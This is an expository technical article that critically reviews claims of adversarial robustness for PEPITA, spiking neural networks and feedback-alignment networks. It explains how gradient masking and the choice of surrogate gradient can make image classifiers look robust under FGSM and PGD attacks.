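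The attack's loss function also matters, because a squared-error gradient rounds to zero sooner than a cross-entropy one. Ding, Wang and Jin (2019), in *advertorch v0.1*, ask users of their library to report the loss function, ε, the number of steps, the step size and whether the attack starts at a random point. Tristany Farinha and colleagues report ε, the number of steps and the step size, but not the loss or the starting point. Ding and colleagues' standard example also assumes that the network returns logits. If it returns softmax probabilities instead, the attacker's gradient includes the derivative of the softmax, whichever loss the attack uses.

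The large step size is a less likely cause of failure. It is ten times the library's default of 0.01, but a pixel can cross the whole allowed range in six steps, and the same settings worked well on the networks chosen for clean accuracy.

### Training on adversarial examples

Tristany Farinha and colleagues also trained both kinds of network on adversarial examples, made either with PGD or with FGSM, which takes much less computation. Training on one-step examples, such as those from FGSM, is called fast adversarial training. The researchers chose these networks by clean accuracy.

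| Data | Rule | Trained on PGD examples: clean | PGD | Trained on FGSM examples: clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Backpropagation | 98.73% | 89.93% | 98.93% | 91.04% | 86.25% |
| MNIST | PEPITA | 98.18% | 97.30% | 98.00% | 97.91% | 97.81% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Backpropagation | 85.16% | 67.42% | 84.90% | 66.31% | 57.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | PEPITA | 83.73% | 83.19% | 80.70% | 80.68% | 80.27% |
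| CIFAR-10 | Backpropagation | 35.83% | 8.58% | 51.56% | 45.06% | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-10 | PEPITA | 45.12% | 44.94% | 41.22% | 41.22% | 41.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | Backpropagation | 12.45% | 2.11% | 26.59% | 2.51% | 1.19% |
| CIFAR-100 | PEPITA | 22.30% | 2.9% | 17.89% | 17.68% | 17.53% |

Backpropagation networks usually have higher clean accuracy on MNIST than PEPITA networks, and clean accuracy can trade off against robustness. Tristany Farinha and colleagues therefore compared the two rules at 13 matched levels of clean accuracy. PGD lowered PEPITA's accuracy by an average of 0.26 points and backpropagation's by 8.05. Doubling the training time did not help backpropagation. However, at each level the researchers kept the networks that did best under attack, so this comparison too could have selected networks whose gradients failed.

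Adversarial training seems to have done little for PEPITA's robustness on MNIST. The network trained on PGD examples had 97.30 percent accuracy under PGD, compared with 97.56 percent for the network selected without adversarial training.

On CIFAR-100, PEPITA's accuracy under PGD follows the learning rate more closely than the type of training. It was 2.9 percent at a learning rate of 0.021 and 0 percent at 0.029, but 17.53 percent at 0.041 and 16.76 percent at 0.061. The network that scored 2.9 percent was trained on PGD examples, while the one that scored 16.76 percent never saw an adversarial example. But the learning rate can't explain everything, because on CIFAR-10, training on PGD examples raised PEPITA's accuracy under PGD from zero to 44.94 percent with the learning rate fixed at 0.012. That gain could be real robustness, but adversarial training also favors weights that give the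 attack a useless gradient, since they make the adversarial examples in the training set harmless.

### The gap between FGSM and PGD

The backpropagation network trained on FGSM examples kept 45.06 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under FGSM but only 0.05 percent under PGD. The network learned to withstand the one-step attack without becoming robust to anything else, a failure researchers call catastrophic overfitting. Vivek, Revanur and colleagues write in *Plug-And-Pipeline* that networks trained on single-step examples "merely appear to be robust" because of masked gradients.

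A simple curve shows how this can happen. Let t be the distance moved along the direction that FGSM chooses, and let the margin be

$$m(t) = 1 - 20t + 70t^2$$

At t = 0 the margin falls steeply, so FGSM takes its full step to t = 0.3, where the margin is 1.3 and the label is still correct. PGD moves 0.1 at a time. Its first step brings the margin to −0.3 and flips the label, and it then moves back and forth between t = 0.1 and t = 0.2, where the margin stays negative. The exact gradient at the image is correct, but it describes the loss only close to the image, and training has curved the loss so that a full step overshoots the region where the margin is negative.

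Part of the gap between FGSM and PGD accuracy may come from a difference in perturbation size. FGSM in advertorch has only one size setting, which the documentation calls the attack step size. Tristany Farinha and colleagues state a step size of 0.1 and a limit of 0.3 for both attacks together, and an earlier version of the paper, *Intrinsic Biologically Plausible Adversarial Training* (2023), gives only the 0.1. If FGSM moved each pixel by 0.1 and PGD by up to 0.3, PGD could change each pixel three times as much, and accuracy could drop much further even if the gradients were sound. Running both attacks at the same ε would settle the question.

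Tristany Farinha and colleagues say that neither rule suffered from catastrophic overfitting, because accuracy under PGD did not drop to zero. That claim is hard to accept for backpropagation on CIFAR-10, unless the gap came from the difference in ε.

Networks trained with PEPITA have almost the same accuracy under FGSM as under PGD, which has been taken as a sign that they generalise better from weak attacks to strong ones. A robust network would show such a small gap, but so would one whose gradient was zero. In that case, FGSM would leave accuracy unchanged, and PGD would lower it slightly by adding random noise. PEPITA's results on CIFAR-10 look much like this, with accuracies of 41.22 percent on clean images, 41.22 percent under FGSM and 41.00 percent under PGD.

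In that row, the spread over the five seeds is 2.01 points for clean accuracy and 2.22 under FGSM, so the individual networks' scores must have changed even though the average did not. Unless one of the figures is a misprint, at least one network classified more images correctly after the attack than before it.

### The authors' explanation

Tristany Farinha and colleagues attribute PEPITA's robustness to its separate feedback pathway. Backpropagation changes the first layer by δ₁xᵀ, and the attacker computes W₁ᵀδ₁, so training and attack use the same signal δ₁. They therefore expect gradient attacks to affect backpropagation networks more than PEPITA networks.

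There is a way in which this could be true. Ignoring momentum, a first layer trained by backpropagation is its starting value minus η times the sum of all the past updates, so the attacker's gradient is

$$W_1^T\delta_1 = W_1(0)^T\delta_1 - \eta\sum_t \big(\delta_1^{(t)}\cdot\delta_1\big)\,x^{(t)}$$

The gradient contains a sum of training images, each weighted by how closely its error signal resembled the attacker's error signal, δ₁. PEPITA replaces the past error signals with h₁ − h₁ᵉʳʳ and adds the small term Fe to each image. If that difference lies at a large angle to δ₁, many weights will be small, and the input gradient may be shorter. For a given margin, a shorter gradient means the attacker needs a larger perturbation.

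However, PEPITA also tends to produce larger output weights, which lengthen δ₁ and have the opposite effect. The networks chosen for clean accuracy had the same feedback pathway and scored about zero. A modest advantage might appear at a smaller ε, where PGD leaves both kinds of network with some accuracy, but Tristany Farinha and colleagues report results for only one value of ε.

The earlier version tests whether any inexact training signal would improve robustness. It adds random noise to backpropagation's teaching signals and finds that no amount makes the networks more robust. It concludes that PEPITA's signal must contain something more specific than noise. The result also fits the saturation hypothesis, because adding noise doesn't restore the error signal that the softmax slope removes. The later version drops this experiment and suggests a more targeted one for future work, with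 noise chosen to turn backpropagation's updates toward PEPITA's.

They acknowledge that they used only FGSM and PGD and call for other white-box and black-box attacks. A transfer attack would be easy here because PGD works on the PEPITA network chosen for clean accuracy, which has the same architecture and training rule as the one chosen for accuracy under attack. If adversarial examples made on the first network fooled the second, they would show directly that the second network's apparent robustness came from gradients that failed to guide the attack.

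No one appears to have independently re-tested these networks. *Forward Learning with Top-Down Feedback* (2023) analyses how PEPITA's forward weights come to align with its feedback and trains deeper networks with the rule. Tristany Farinha and colleagues suggest measuring the robustness of such networks too. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026) makes a similar claim for a different biologically motivated rule, also based on FGSM and PGD attacks. Its networks' accuracy under PGD stayed stable up to a perturbation of 0.1 and then declined linearly. The decline shows that PGD has some effect, but the flat part could come from either robustness or a weak gradient.

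## Spiking networks, where gradient attacks need a surrogate

The exact gradient worked well against PEPITA networks trained at a lower learning rate, so if it was useless against the others, the cause was their training. In a spiking network, the exact gradient is zero for almost every image, however the network was trained. Every gradient attack on such a network therefore needs a surrogate derivative, and the attacker's choice of surrogate can determine whether the network looks robust.

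### A neuron with no usable derivative

Spiking networks imitate the way biological neurons communicate, through brief pulses instead of continuous values. They interest engineers mainly because specialised chips can run them on very little power. The usual model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which keeps a running total called its membrane potential, u. At each time step t, part of the old total leaks away and new input arrives:

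$$u[t] = \tau\,u[t-1]\,(1-s[t-1]) + \sum_j w_j\, s_j[t],\qquad s[t] = 1 \text{ if } u[t]\ge\theta,\ \text{otherwise } 0$$

The leak factor τ is at most 1, and the sⱼ are the outputs of the neurons in the layer below. When u reaches the threshold θ, the neuron spikes (s = 1), and the factor 1 − s then resets its potential to zero. The network classifies an image over several time steps, often four or eight. It receives either the same pixel values at every step (direct encoding) or random spikes, with each pixel's brightness as the probability of a spike (Poisson encoding).

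A neuron with τ = 0.9, θ = 1 and a constant input of 0.4 reaches potentials of 0.4, 0.76 and then 1.08, so it spikes at the third step. An input of 0.41 also makes it spike at the third step, so the output doesn't change and its derivative is zero. An input of 0.36 delays the spike to the fourth step. The output therefore jumps at some input between 0.36 and 0.4, where it has no derivative. Every route from the loss back to a pixel passes through at least one such step function, so the exact gradient is zero even for an attacker who knows every weight.

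Training needs a gradient too. The standard method treats the time steps as extra layers, runs backpropagation through all of them, and replaces the derivative of each spike with a smooth or boxy function of u. Two common choices are the rectangle of width w and the derivative of an arctangent with sharpness α:

$$g_{\text{rect}}(u) = \frac{1}{w}\ \text{ if } |u-\theta|<\frac{w}{2},\ \text{otherwise } 0,\qquad g_{\text{atan}}(u) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1+\left(\frac{\pi}{2}\alpha\,(u-\theta)\right)^2\right]}$$

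The area under both curves is 1, so a narrower curve is also taller. With θ = 1, a neuron receives the following derivative at three different potentials:

| Surrogate | u = 0.95 | u = 0.7 | u = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, w = 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Rectangle, w = 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rectangle, w = 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Arctangent, α = 1 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| Arctangent, α = 2 | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.14 |
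| Arctangent, α = 10 | 3.09 | 0.22 | 0.03 |

FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so the direction of each step depends on how much weight the surrogate gives to some neurons relative to others. Suppose that brightening a pixel can raise the potentials of two neurons by at most 0.1. One is at 0.95, and its spike would lower the classification margin by 1. The other is at 0.2, and its spike would raise the margin by 3. Only the first can fire. With the rectangle of width 0.5, the gradient of the margin is −2, and the attacker correctly brightens the pixel. With the rectangle of width 2, it is −0.5 + 1.5 = 1, so the attacker darkens the pixel and achieves nothing. But a narrow surrogate can fail too. If all the neurons were at 0.7, the rectangle of width 0.5 would give a gradient of zero, although several small changes together might make them fire.

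A trained spiking network classifies inputs without using the surrogate. Lun, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, call the surrogate "invisible" for this reason. An attacker may have all the weights of a released model without knowing which surrogate was used to train it.

### The claim of inherent robustness

*Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, by Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020), presented spiking networks as a possible defense against adversarial examples. Sharmin and colleagues attribute the networks' robustness to Poisson encoding, which makes the input coarser, and to the leak, which makes the neurons spike less. They attacked the networks using FGSM and PGD with ε = 8/255, running PGD for seven steps of 2/255. For the backward pass, they used either a linear surrogate or one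 that decays with the time since the neuron's last spike. They passed gradients through the Poisson encoder by treating the average of its random spikes as the image itself, which amounts to using the identity in the backward pass.

The table gives accuracy under PGD. For the transfer attack, they made the examples on a separately trained non-spiking network.

| Network and data | Non-spiking, white-box | Spiking, white-box | Non-spiking, transfer | Spiking, transfer |
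|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG5, CIFAR-10 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 9.3% | 16.0% |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 1.9% | 4.9% | 41.5% | 46.5% |
| VGG11, CIFAR-100 | 8.5% | 6.3% | 15.6% | 16.5% |

Even in 2020, white-box PGD left the spiking networks with almost no accuracy, and on CIFAR-100 they did worse than the non-spiking network. The claim depends mostly on the transfer results. Sharmin and colleagues preferred these because all the networks were tested on the same images. But the surrogate model was a non-spiking network with the same architecture as the targets, which made the non-spiking target easier to fool.

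Another of their experiments suggests that the spiking gradients were poor. When they attacked a spiking network, PGD examples made on another spiking network lowered the target's accuracy to 17.0 percent, while examples made on a non-spiking network lowered it to 9.7 percent. One would expect the more similar network to produce the stronger attack. They concluded that attacks made on non-spiking networks are stronger, and an inaccurate surrogate derivative would explain why.

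Liang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Adversarial Attack in Spiking Neural Networks with Spike-Compatible Gradient*, attacked networks whose inputs were spikes and sometimes found that every entry of the gradient was zero. When that happened, their attack flipped a limited number of input spikes at random until a nonzero gradient appeared.

### One network, seven surrogates

In *Attacking the Spike*, Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) attacked each spiking network with Auto-PGD, trying seven surrogates in the backward pass while leaving the forward pass unchanged. Jiménez Sanfiz and Akrout's comparison lacked this kind of experiment.

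Most papers on spiking networks report an attack's success rate among the images that the network had classified correctly. Subtracting it from 100 gives the share that stays correct, which is easier to compare with robust accuracy. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, these shares are:

| Surrogate in the attack | VGG-16 trained with a surrogate | VGG-16 converted from a non-spiking network | ResNet-18 with adversarial training | VGG-16 trained with HIRE |
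|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 5.4% | 5.9% | 44.6% | 8.9% |
| Gaussian | 9.4% | 6.9% | 45.6% | 19.3% |
| Piecewise linear | 10.1% | 6.5% | 45.5% | 19.3% |
| Sigmoid | 21.2% | 58.3% | 44.5% | 34.2% |
| Rectangle | 24.9% | 9.8% | 44.0% | 30.9% |
| Piecewise exponential | 80.4% | 78.2% | 59.6% | 68.7% |
| Fast sigmoid | 82.6% | 16.5% | 65.9% | 6.4% |

In the first column, the same network keeps 82.6 percent of its correct answers under one attack and 5.4 percent under another. The two attacks differ only in the formula for the surrogate. Earlier work had found that many different surrogates can train a spiking network well, but a backward path that is good enough for training can be nearly useless for an attack, as is also the case with feedback matrices.

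Attacks using the fast sigmoid also show one of the warning signs of gradient masking. On CIFAR-100, raising ε fivefold, from 0.0062 to 0.031, increased their success rate against the network trained with a surrogate only from 17.8 to 19.7 percent. With the arctangent, the success rate rose from 61.8 to 99.0 percent. A tester who had tried only the fast sigmoid could have seen from the nearly flat curve that something was wrong.

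No surrogate was best everywhere. The fast sigmoid was the worst choice against two of the networks in the table but the best of the seven against HIRE. The piecewise exponential did badly in all four columns, yet it was the best choice against an ordinary spiking ResNet on ImageNet. (As printed, its formula grows with distance from the threshold, which is probably a misprint.)

*HIRE-SNN* (2021) introduced HIRE, a training method that adds crafted noise to the training images to try to harness the "inherent robustness" of spiking networks. When Auto-PGD used the spike-timing surrogate associated with HIRE, only 1.5 percent of the images were still classified correctly.

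To avoid depending on a single surrogate, Xu and colleagues built an attack called MDSE. At each iteration, it computes a gradient with every surrogate in a set, takes a trial step along each, and keeps the step that raises the loss the most. This works because the forward pass is exact, so the attacker can always measure whether a step raised the loss, even without the true gradient. MDSE can also blend the gradients of several models to fool them all with one image. Against pairs of adversarially trained spiking networks, it was about three times as effective as Auto-PGD, counting an image only when it fooled both networks.

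If a spiking network was converted from a non-spiking one, an attacker can craft examples on the non-spiking version, which has ordinary gradients. Conversion copies the weights and adjusts the thresholds so that each neuron's firing rate approximates a ReLU. In Xu and colleagues' transfer tests, examples made on a non-spiking ResNet fooled a converted one 98.3 percent of the time, whereas white-box attacks with an arctangent surrogate fooled it only 48.7 percent of the time. This gap would be another sign of gradient masking. However, the white-box results in that table may not be reliable, because they include a success rate of only 83.9 percent against a plain VGG-16 attacked with its own exact gradients.

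### Differentiating the firing rate

Bu, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, avoided differentiating individual spikes. They first shuffled the order of every neuron's spikes to test whether spike timing carries information. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 changed by less than one percentage point, so information passes between layers almost entirely through firing rates (the number of spikes divided by the number of time steps).

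Firing rates follow the input much more smoothly than single spikes do. The neuron in the example above fires every third step with an input of 0.4, every second step with 0.6 and every step with 1. Bu and colleagues' rate gradient approximation (RGA) uses straight lines to approximate the relationship between input and firing rate.

1. Run the real spiking network, and record each neuron's firing rate r and average input I.
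2. Start from the loss and go back through the layers once, instead of once for every time step.
3. At each neuron, multiply by the slope of the approximate curve. For a neuron without leak, the slope is

$$\frac{\partial r}{\partial I} = \frac{1}{\beta\theta}\ \text{ if } 0\le I\le\beta\theta,\ \text{otherwise } 0$$

They set β = 2, which keeps the slope above zero for inputs up to twice the threshold. For leaky neurons, they use two line segments. With τ = 0.9 and θ = 1, the slope is 0.2 for inputs below 0.1 and about 0.52 for inputs from 0.1 to 2.

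The next table compares RGA to ordinary backpropagation through time with a surrogate gradient. The network is VGG-11 without leak, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and the figures are again the share of images the network still classifies correctly under attack.

| Input and attack | Ordinary surrogate | RGA |
|---|---|---|
| Direct encoding, FGSM | 13.7% | 6.3% |
| Direct encoding, PGD with 5 steps | 0.5% | 0.2% |
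| Poisson encoding, FGSM | 45.0% | 42.0% |
| Poisson encoding, PGD with 5 steps | 48.1% | 42.9% |

With direct encoding, even the ordinary surrogate is enough for an iterated attack to leave the network with almost no accuracy. Bu and colleagues also varied the leak, which Sharmin and colleagues had thought protective, and found that the spiking network was no more robust than a non-spiking one at any setting.

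Poisson encoding looks more robust, but attacks through both surrogates work better with one step than with five, which is another sign that the gradient is misleading. The encoder draws new random spikes each time, so the gradient changes between attack steps for reasons unrelated to the image. Running the attack's copy of the network for twice as many time steps reduces this randomness. With that change, the network still classified 39.5 percent of the images correctly under FGSM through RGA.

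Hao, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Threaten spiking neural networks through combining rate and temporal information*, restored some timing information to the backward pass. Their attack, HART, uses both firing rates and the order of spikes. Lun and colleagues tested PGD on an adversarially trained ResNet-18, with CIFAR-10 and ε = 8/255. The network classified 53.5 percent of the images correctly when the attack used RGA gradients and 40.4 percent when it used HART gradients.

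An attack method designed for one kind of network can fail on another. Lun and colleagues also attacked a spiking transformer on ImageNet at ε = 8/255. With RGA, PGD fooled it on only 2.84 percent of the images, less than FGSM's 4.97 percent. With the surrogate used in training, PGD fooled it on 99.89 percent.

### Fitting the surrogate to the membrane potential

Lun and colleagues wanted a surrogate that an attacker could derive from the network itself. They started from a finite difference: push the potential up and down by a random amount, and see whether the neuron's output changes. If the pushes are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the average result is a Gaussian curve centred on the threshold. They set σ to the standard deviation of the membrane potential, measured while the network runs, and shifted the curve to the right by b = 0.5σ:

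$$g(u) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,\sigma}\exp\left(-\frac{(u-\theta-b)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

The shift puts more weight on neurons that might stop firing. Without it, nearly all of the weight falls on neurons that might start, because most neurons are below their threshold most of the time.

They call the result a potential-dependent surrogate gradient, or PDSG. On the adversarially trained ResNet-18, which classified 90.65 percent of clean images correctly, PGD left these shares correct:

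| Backward pass | ε = 2/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate from training | 95.8% | 71.8% |
| RGA | 92.4% | 53.5% |
| HART | 90.1% | 40.4% |
| PDSG | 89.3% | 37.8% |

At the larger ε, the network correctly classifies about 65 percent of all test images when the attack uses the training surrogate and about 34 percent when the attack uses PDSG.

PDSG's advantage was less consistent at the smaller ε. Across seven combinations of network, data and encoding, PGD with PDSG did worse than PGD with the training surrogate in four cases at 2/255 but in only one at 8/255. This may be because PDSG's width depends on σ, the spread of potentials across inputs, and not on ε. That spread can be much larger than the distance a small perturbation can move the potentials, and a good surrogate has to describe how the layer responds within that distance.

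Event cameras, which record changes in brightness as they happen, need a different attack because their input pixels are often only 0 or 1. Lun and colleagues' sparse dynamic attack uses the surrogate gradient to shortlist pixels, tests each flip on the real network, and keeps those that lower the margin. It then undoes any flips that turned out to be unnecessary. On CIFAR10-DVS, an event-camera version of CIFAR-10, it fooled the network on 82 of 100 images by changing fewer than 800 pixels, or 0.24 percent of the input. With the training surrogate in place of PDSG, it still fooled the network on 78, probably because testing flips on the real network corrects many of the gradient's mistakes.

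### A different sharpness for every neuron

The most thorough evaluation so far is *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025; presented at CVPR 2026). Its attack gives each neuron its own surrogate at each time step and adjusts that surrogate during the attack.

They measure how much of the gradient a surrogate loses. If a neuron is at distance x from its threshold, G(x) is the area under the surrogate within that distance on either side. When G is close to 1, nearly all of the curve lies closer to the threshold than the neuron does, so the neuron gets almost no gradient. For the true derivative of a step, G is 1 everywhere except at the threshold itself. A sharper surrogate is closer to the truth but pushes G toward 1, so they choose the sharpest curve that keeps the average of G below a limit A. Because G is concave,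 it is enough to set

$$\alpha = \frac{G^{-1}(A)}{\mathbb{E}|u-\theta|},\qquad \text{for the arctangent: } \alpha = \frac{2\tan(\pi A/2)}{\pi\,\mathbb{E}|u-\theta|}$$

where G⁻¹ is computed for a sharpness of 1. The attack keeps a running average of |u − θ| for every neuron and time step, adds a small allowance for how much that distance fluctuates, and recomputes α at each iteration. The attacker finds the best A by trial.

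With A = 0.87, one of the values Wang and colleagues used, a neuron that is typically 0.05 from its threshold gets α ≈ 61, and one typically 0.8 away gets α ≈ 3.8 (leaving out the allowance). Their surrogate derivatives at those distances are 1.26 and 0.08. In effect, a neuron's derivative at its typical distance from the threshold is inversely proportional to that distance, so neurons near the threshold contribute most to the gradient but distant ones still contribute. Wang and colleagues call this the adaptive sharpness surrogate gradient (ASSG).

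They also replaced PGD's sign step. Their version, SA-PGD, divides a running average of each pixel's past gradients by a running measure of their size, and limits the pixel's movement to the current step size. A pixel whose gradient keeps changing sign therefore moves less, which helps when the gradients are noisy.

The networks were 19-layer spiking ResNets for CIFAR-10. All had some form of adversarial training, with PGD examples at ε = 8/255, and the attacks used the same ε and 100 iterations. Assuming that success rates again refer to correctly classified images, the shares that stayed correct were:

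| Training | Clean accuracy | Training surrogate, Auto-PGD | HART, Auto-PGD | ASSG, Auto-PGD | ASSG, SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (AT) | 78.69% | 24.6% | 22.8% | 15.9% | 11.6% |
| AT with weight regularisation | 80.03% | 29.2% | 26.9% | 18.5% | 13.6% |
| AT with a sparse-gradient penalty | 77.93% | 39.2% | 34.2% | 26.2% | 23.0% |
| TRADES | 81.06% | 33.7% | 29.4% | 24.1% | 20.4% |

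The largest drop was on a network of parallel spiking neurons, a newer design without the usual reset. Under Auto-PGD, the network kept 55.3 percent of its correct answers when the attack took its gradients from HART and 21.5 percent when it took them from the training surrogate. Under SA-PGD with ASSG, it kept 1.4 percent. HART's derivation assumes a particular kind of neuron that this network does not use.

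In these tests, PDSG and RGA produced weaker attacks than the training surrogate, although their inventors had reported the opposite. Wang and colleagues think the earlier comparisons stopped too soon, because they ran PGD for at most ten iterations and may have favored methods that only start faster. The studies may also have used different training surrogates. Lun and colleagues trained their standard ResNet-18 with a rectangle of width 1, and in their tests the arctangent produced a much stronger attack on it than the rectangle did.

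### Reuse the training surrogate or search for a better one?

An attacker has some reason to reuse the surrogate from training, because the weights developed under it and may have adapted to it, as in feedback alignment. Lun and colleagues trained the same ResNet-18 with different surrogates and attacked each version with FGSM at ε = 8/255. The table shows how many images were still classified correctly when the attacker reused the training surrogate, used the best of the five fixed shapes, or used PDSG.

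| Surrogate in training | Same surrogate in the attack | Best fixed surrogate | PDSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle, w = 0.5 | 70.8% | 34.7% (arctangent) | 20.2% |
| Rectangle, w = 1 | 47.6% | 31.4% (arctangent) | 20.4% |
| Rectangle, w = 2 | 27.0% | 27.0% (the same) | 15.3% |
| Triangle | 63.7% | 31.9% (arctangent) | 20.2% |
| Arctangent | 33.1% | 33.1% (the same) | 17.9% |

Each of the three rectangles worked better against the network trained with it than against the networks trained with the other fixed shapes, which is some sign of adaptation. But the effect is small compared with the differences between surrogates, and reusing the narrow rectangle for the attack would have made a fragile network look quite robust.

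The HIRE networks show the same pattern. The spike-timing surrogate gave the strongest attack of the eight on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it left 32.0 percent of images correctly classified, while the piecewise linear surrogate left 4.1 percent.

SA-PGD with the training surrogate succeeded on 75.1 percent of the images against Wang and colleagues' network with ordinary adversarial training. Choosing the best single sharpness for an arctangent surrogate raised this to 84.0 percent, and adapting the sharpness for each neuron raised it to 88.4 percent. About two thirds of the improvement therefore came from tuning one number, which any tester can do.

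A surrogate also has to suit the attack. SpikeFool, an older method for binary inputs, fooled 70 of 100 CIFAR10-DVS images within 800 changed pixels when it used the training surrogate, but only 8 with PDSG. A tester should therefore try the training surrogate and several others at different widths, and count an image as robust only if the attack fails with all of them.

### What remains under the strongest attack

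Wang and colleagues' four CIFAR-10 networks kept between about 9 and 18 percent accuracy, measured over all test images, under ASSG with SA-PGD. Mądry and colleagues' non-spiking network kept 44 percent under AutoAttack at nearly the same ε. The comparison is rough because the architectures differ, but it doesn't support the idea that spikes make a network more robust.

Part of the shortfall may come from the training. Adversarial training usually creates its examples with five to ten steps of PGD through the training surrogate, and Wang and colleagues argue that such weak examples seriously limit what the network can learn. Thermometer encoding had the same problem. A better surrogate might therefore improve the defence as well as the attack.

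The highest scores for directly encoded CIFAR-10 networks come from weaker attacks. Lun and colleagues' adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept about 34 percent accuracy under PDSG, but PGD ran for no more than ten iterations. The adversarially trained ResNet-18 in Xu and colleagues' comparison, which was also trained on a large set of generated images, classified 66.8 percent of clean images correctly. Under the attack with the best surrogate, it still classified 44 percent of those images correctly, or about 29 percent of all images. That attack ran for 40 iterations and did not use an adaptive surrogate. Even with ASSG, the attack success rate was still rising slightly after 1,000 iterations, so all of these robust accuracies could fall further.

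The robustness of Poisson encoding is still hard to judge. Wang and colleagues averaged the gradient over the encoder's random draws. Their strongest attack, which used HART instead of ASSG, left 36.4 percent of the originally correct images still correctly classified. Clean accuracy was 71.81 percent, so this is about 26 percent of all images. Nobody knows how much of that accuracy would remain if the attack averaged over more draws.

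New defences continue to target the quantities that make these attacks difficult. *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026) identifies neurons close to their thresholds as the main weakness, because small disturbances can change whether they fire. Its method makes the gradient sparser and the firing probabilistic, and it reports significantly better robustness under standard attacks.

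Moving potentials further from the threshold could bring real robustness, since a neuron then needs a larger change in potential to cross it. But if the distance doubles and each pixel's effect on the potential doubles too, the attacker needs exactly the same perturbation as before, while a surrogate of fixed width returns a smaller gradient. Saturated networks looked robust for much the same reason. Random firing also makes the gradient noisy, so the attacker has to average it.

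In Wang and colleagues' table, most of the sparse-gradient penalty's benefit remained under the stronger attack. Adding the penalty to adversarial training raised accuracy by 14.6 percentage points when the attack used the training surrogate, and by 11.4 points under ASSG with SA-PGD. Accuracy with the penalty still fell from 39.2 to 23.0 percent between the two attacks.

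## Partly aligned feedback and equilibrium propagation

Two recent robustness claims concern networks that, unlike spiking networks, have usable exact gradients. One group trained feedforward networks with feedback matrices that start out partly aligned with the forward weights. Computing the exact gradient for these networks takes one backward pass, but it is unclear whether the group used it in its attacks. Another group trained networks that settle into an answer over many steps. Its attacks used the exact gradient, which takes dozens of steps to compute for each image.

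### Aligning the weights once

Feedback alignment (FA) starts with feedback at about 90 degrees to the transposed forward weights and relies on training to reduce the angle. Cheon, Bae and Paik (2025), in *One-Time Soft Alignment Enables Resilient Learning without Weight Transport*, reduce it before training begins. For each layer they draw a random feedback matrix B and a second random matrix R of the same kind, and set the forward weights to

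$$W = B^T\cos\theta + R\sin\theta$$

R is nearly perpendicular to Bᵀ, so θ is the angle between W and Bᵀ. At 0 degrees W and Bᵀ are identical, and at 90 degrees the method is ordinary FA. After this step B stays fixed and W trains by FA, so the angle can change. It grows in networks that start well aligned and shrinks in those that start at 90 degrees.

Most of the experiments used a small network with two hidden layers of 512 ReLU units. Its accuracy on unattacked images depends strongly on the initial angle:

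| Training | Initial angle | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | always 0° | 53.3% | 24.2% |
| FA, aligned once | 0° | 53.0% | 23.3% |
| FA, aligned once | 30° | 52.3% | 22.9% |
| FA, aligned once | 60° | 51.1% | 20.7% |
| Ordinary FA | 90° | 47.2% | 16.8% |

In a network with five convolutional layers, perfect initial alignment raised FA's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.4 to 65.6 percent, still well below backpropagation's 73.1 percent.

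Cheon and colleagues then attacked the CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM, raising ε from 0 to 0.05, and repeated the test with the basic iterative method and PGD. The backpropagation network lost accuracy rapidly under all three attacks, while the networks with fixed feedback kept significantly more. At ε = 0.03, close to the usual limit, networks that had started at larger angles did better still. They reported the results under attack only as curves and did not run a query or transfer attack.

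### Which path did the attack take?

Cheon and colleagues suggest that the weights' gradual loss of alignment "reduces the impact of adversarial perturbations". Because the feedback matrices take no part in classification, misalignment could have had this effect only by leading the network to learn different, more robust forward weights, or by misdirecting an attacker who computed gradients through B.

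It is unclear from the paper's description which gradient the attack used. Cheon and colleagues give the usual FGSM formula with the gradient ∇ₓL, but they also write FA's training signal, Bδ, as a derivative of the loss, which it isn't. If their code also treats Bδ as a derivative, the gradient it returns would be the signal that went through B. They had not released the code when they published the paper.

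If the attack did go through B, it would have become weaker as the initial angle grew, which is the order they report. The network has two feedback matrices above its first layer. Before training, and leaving out the ReLUs, the cosine between the signal they deliver and the exact one is

$$\cos^2\theta$$

An attack through B would then keep 75 percent of its first-order effect at 30 degrees, 25 percent at 60 degrees and none at 90 degrees. Training moves the angles closer together, which narrows these differences but probably doesn't reverse the order.

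The step from the first layer to the pixels could weaken the attack further. According to an appendix, the first layer has no backward weights, in which case the attack presumably used the exact transpose there. But the printed algorithm gives every layer a B, including the first, and aligns the forward weights with it. As in other FA networks, training would not use the first layer's B. At small θ, this B would start close to the transpose, but the first layer's weights would then move away from it, with nothing to realign them.

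Another result fits a misdirected attack. Cheon and colleagues also tested the networks on images with fifteen kinds of ordinary damage, such as blur, snow and JPEG compression. Here, better initial alignment made the networks more robust, which is the opposite of the result under attack. They explain the result for damaged images by a flatter loss landscape, meaning that the loss rises less when the weights change. It's possible for the same networks to resist damage better and attacks worse, because an average disturbance and the worst one are different things. But if the attack simply failed when alignment was poor, there is no conflict to explain. (Accuracy on damaged images also depends on accuracy on clean ones, which favours the aligned networks.)

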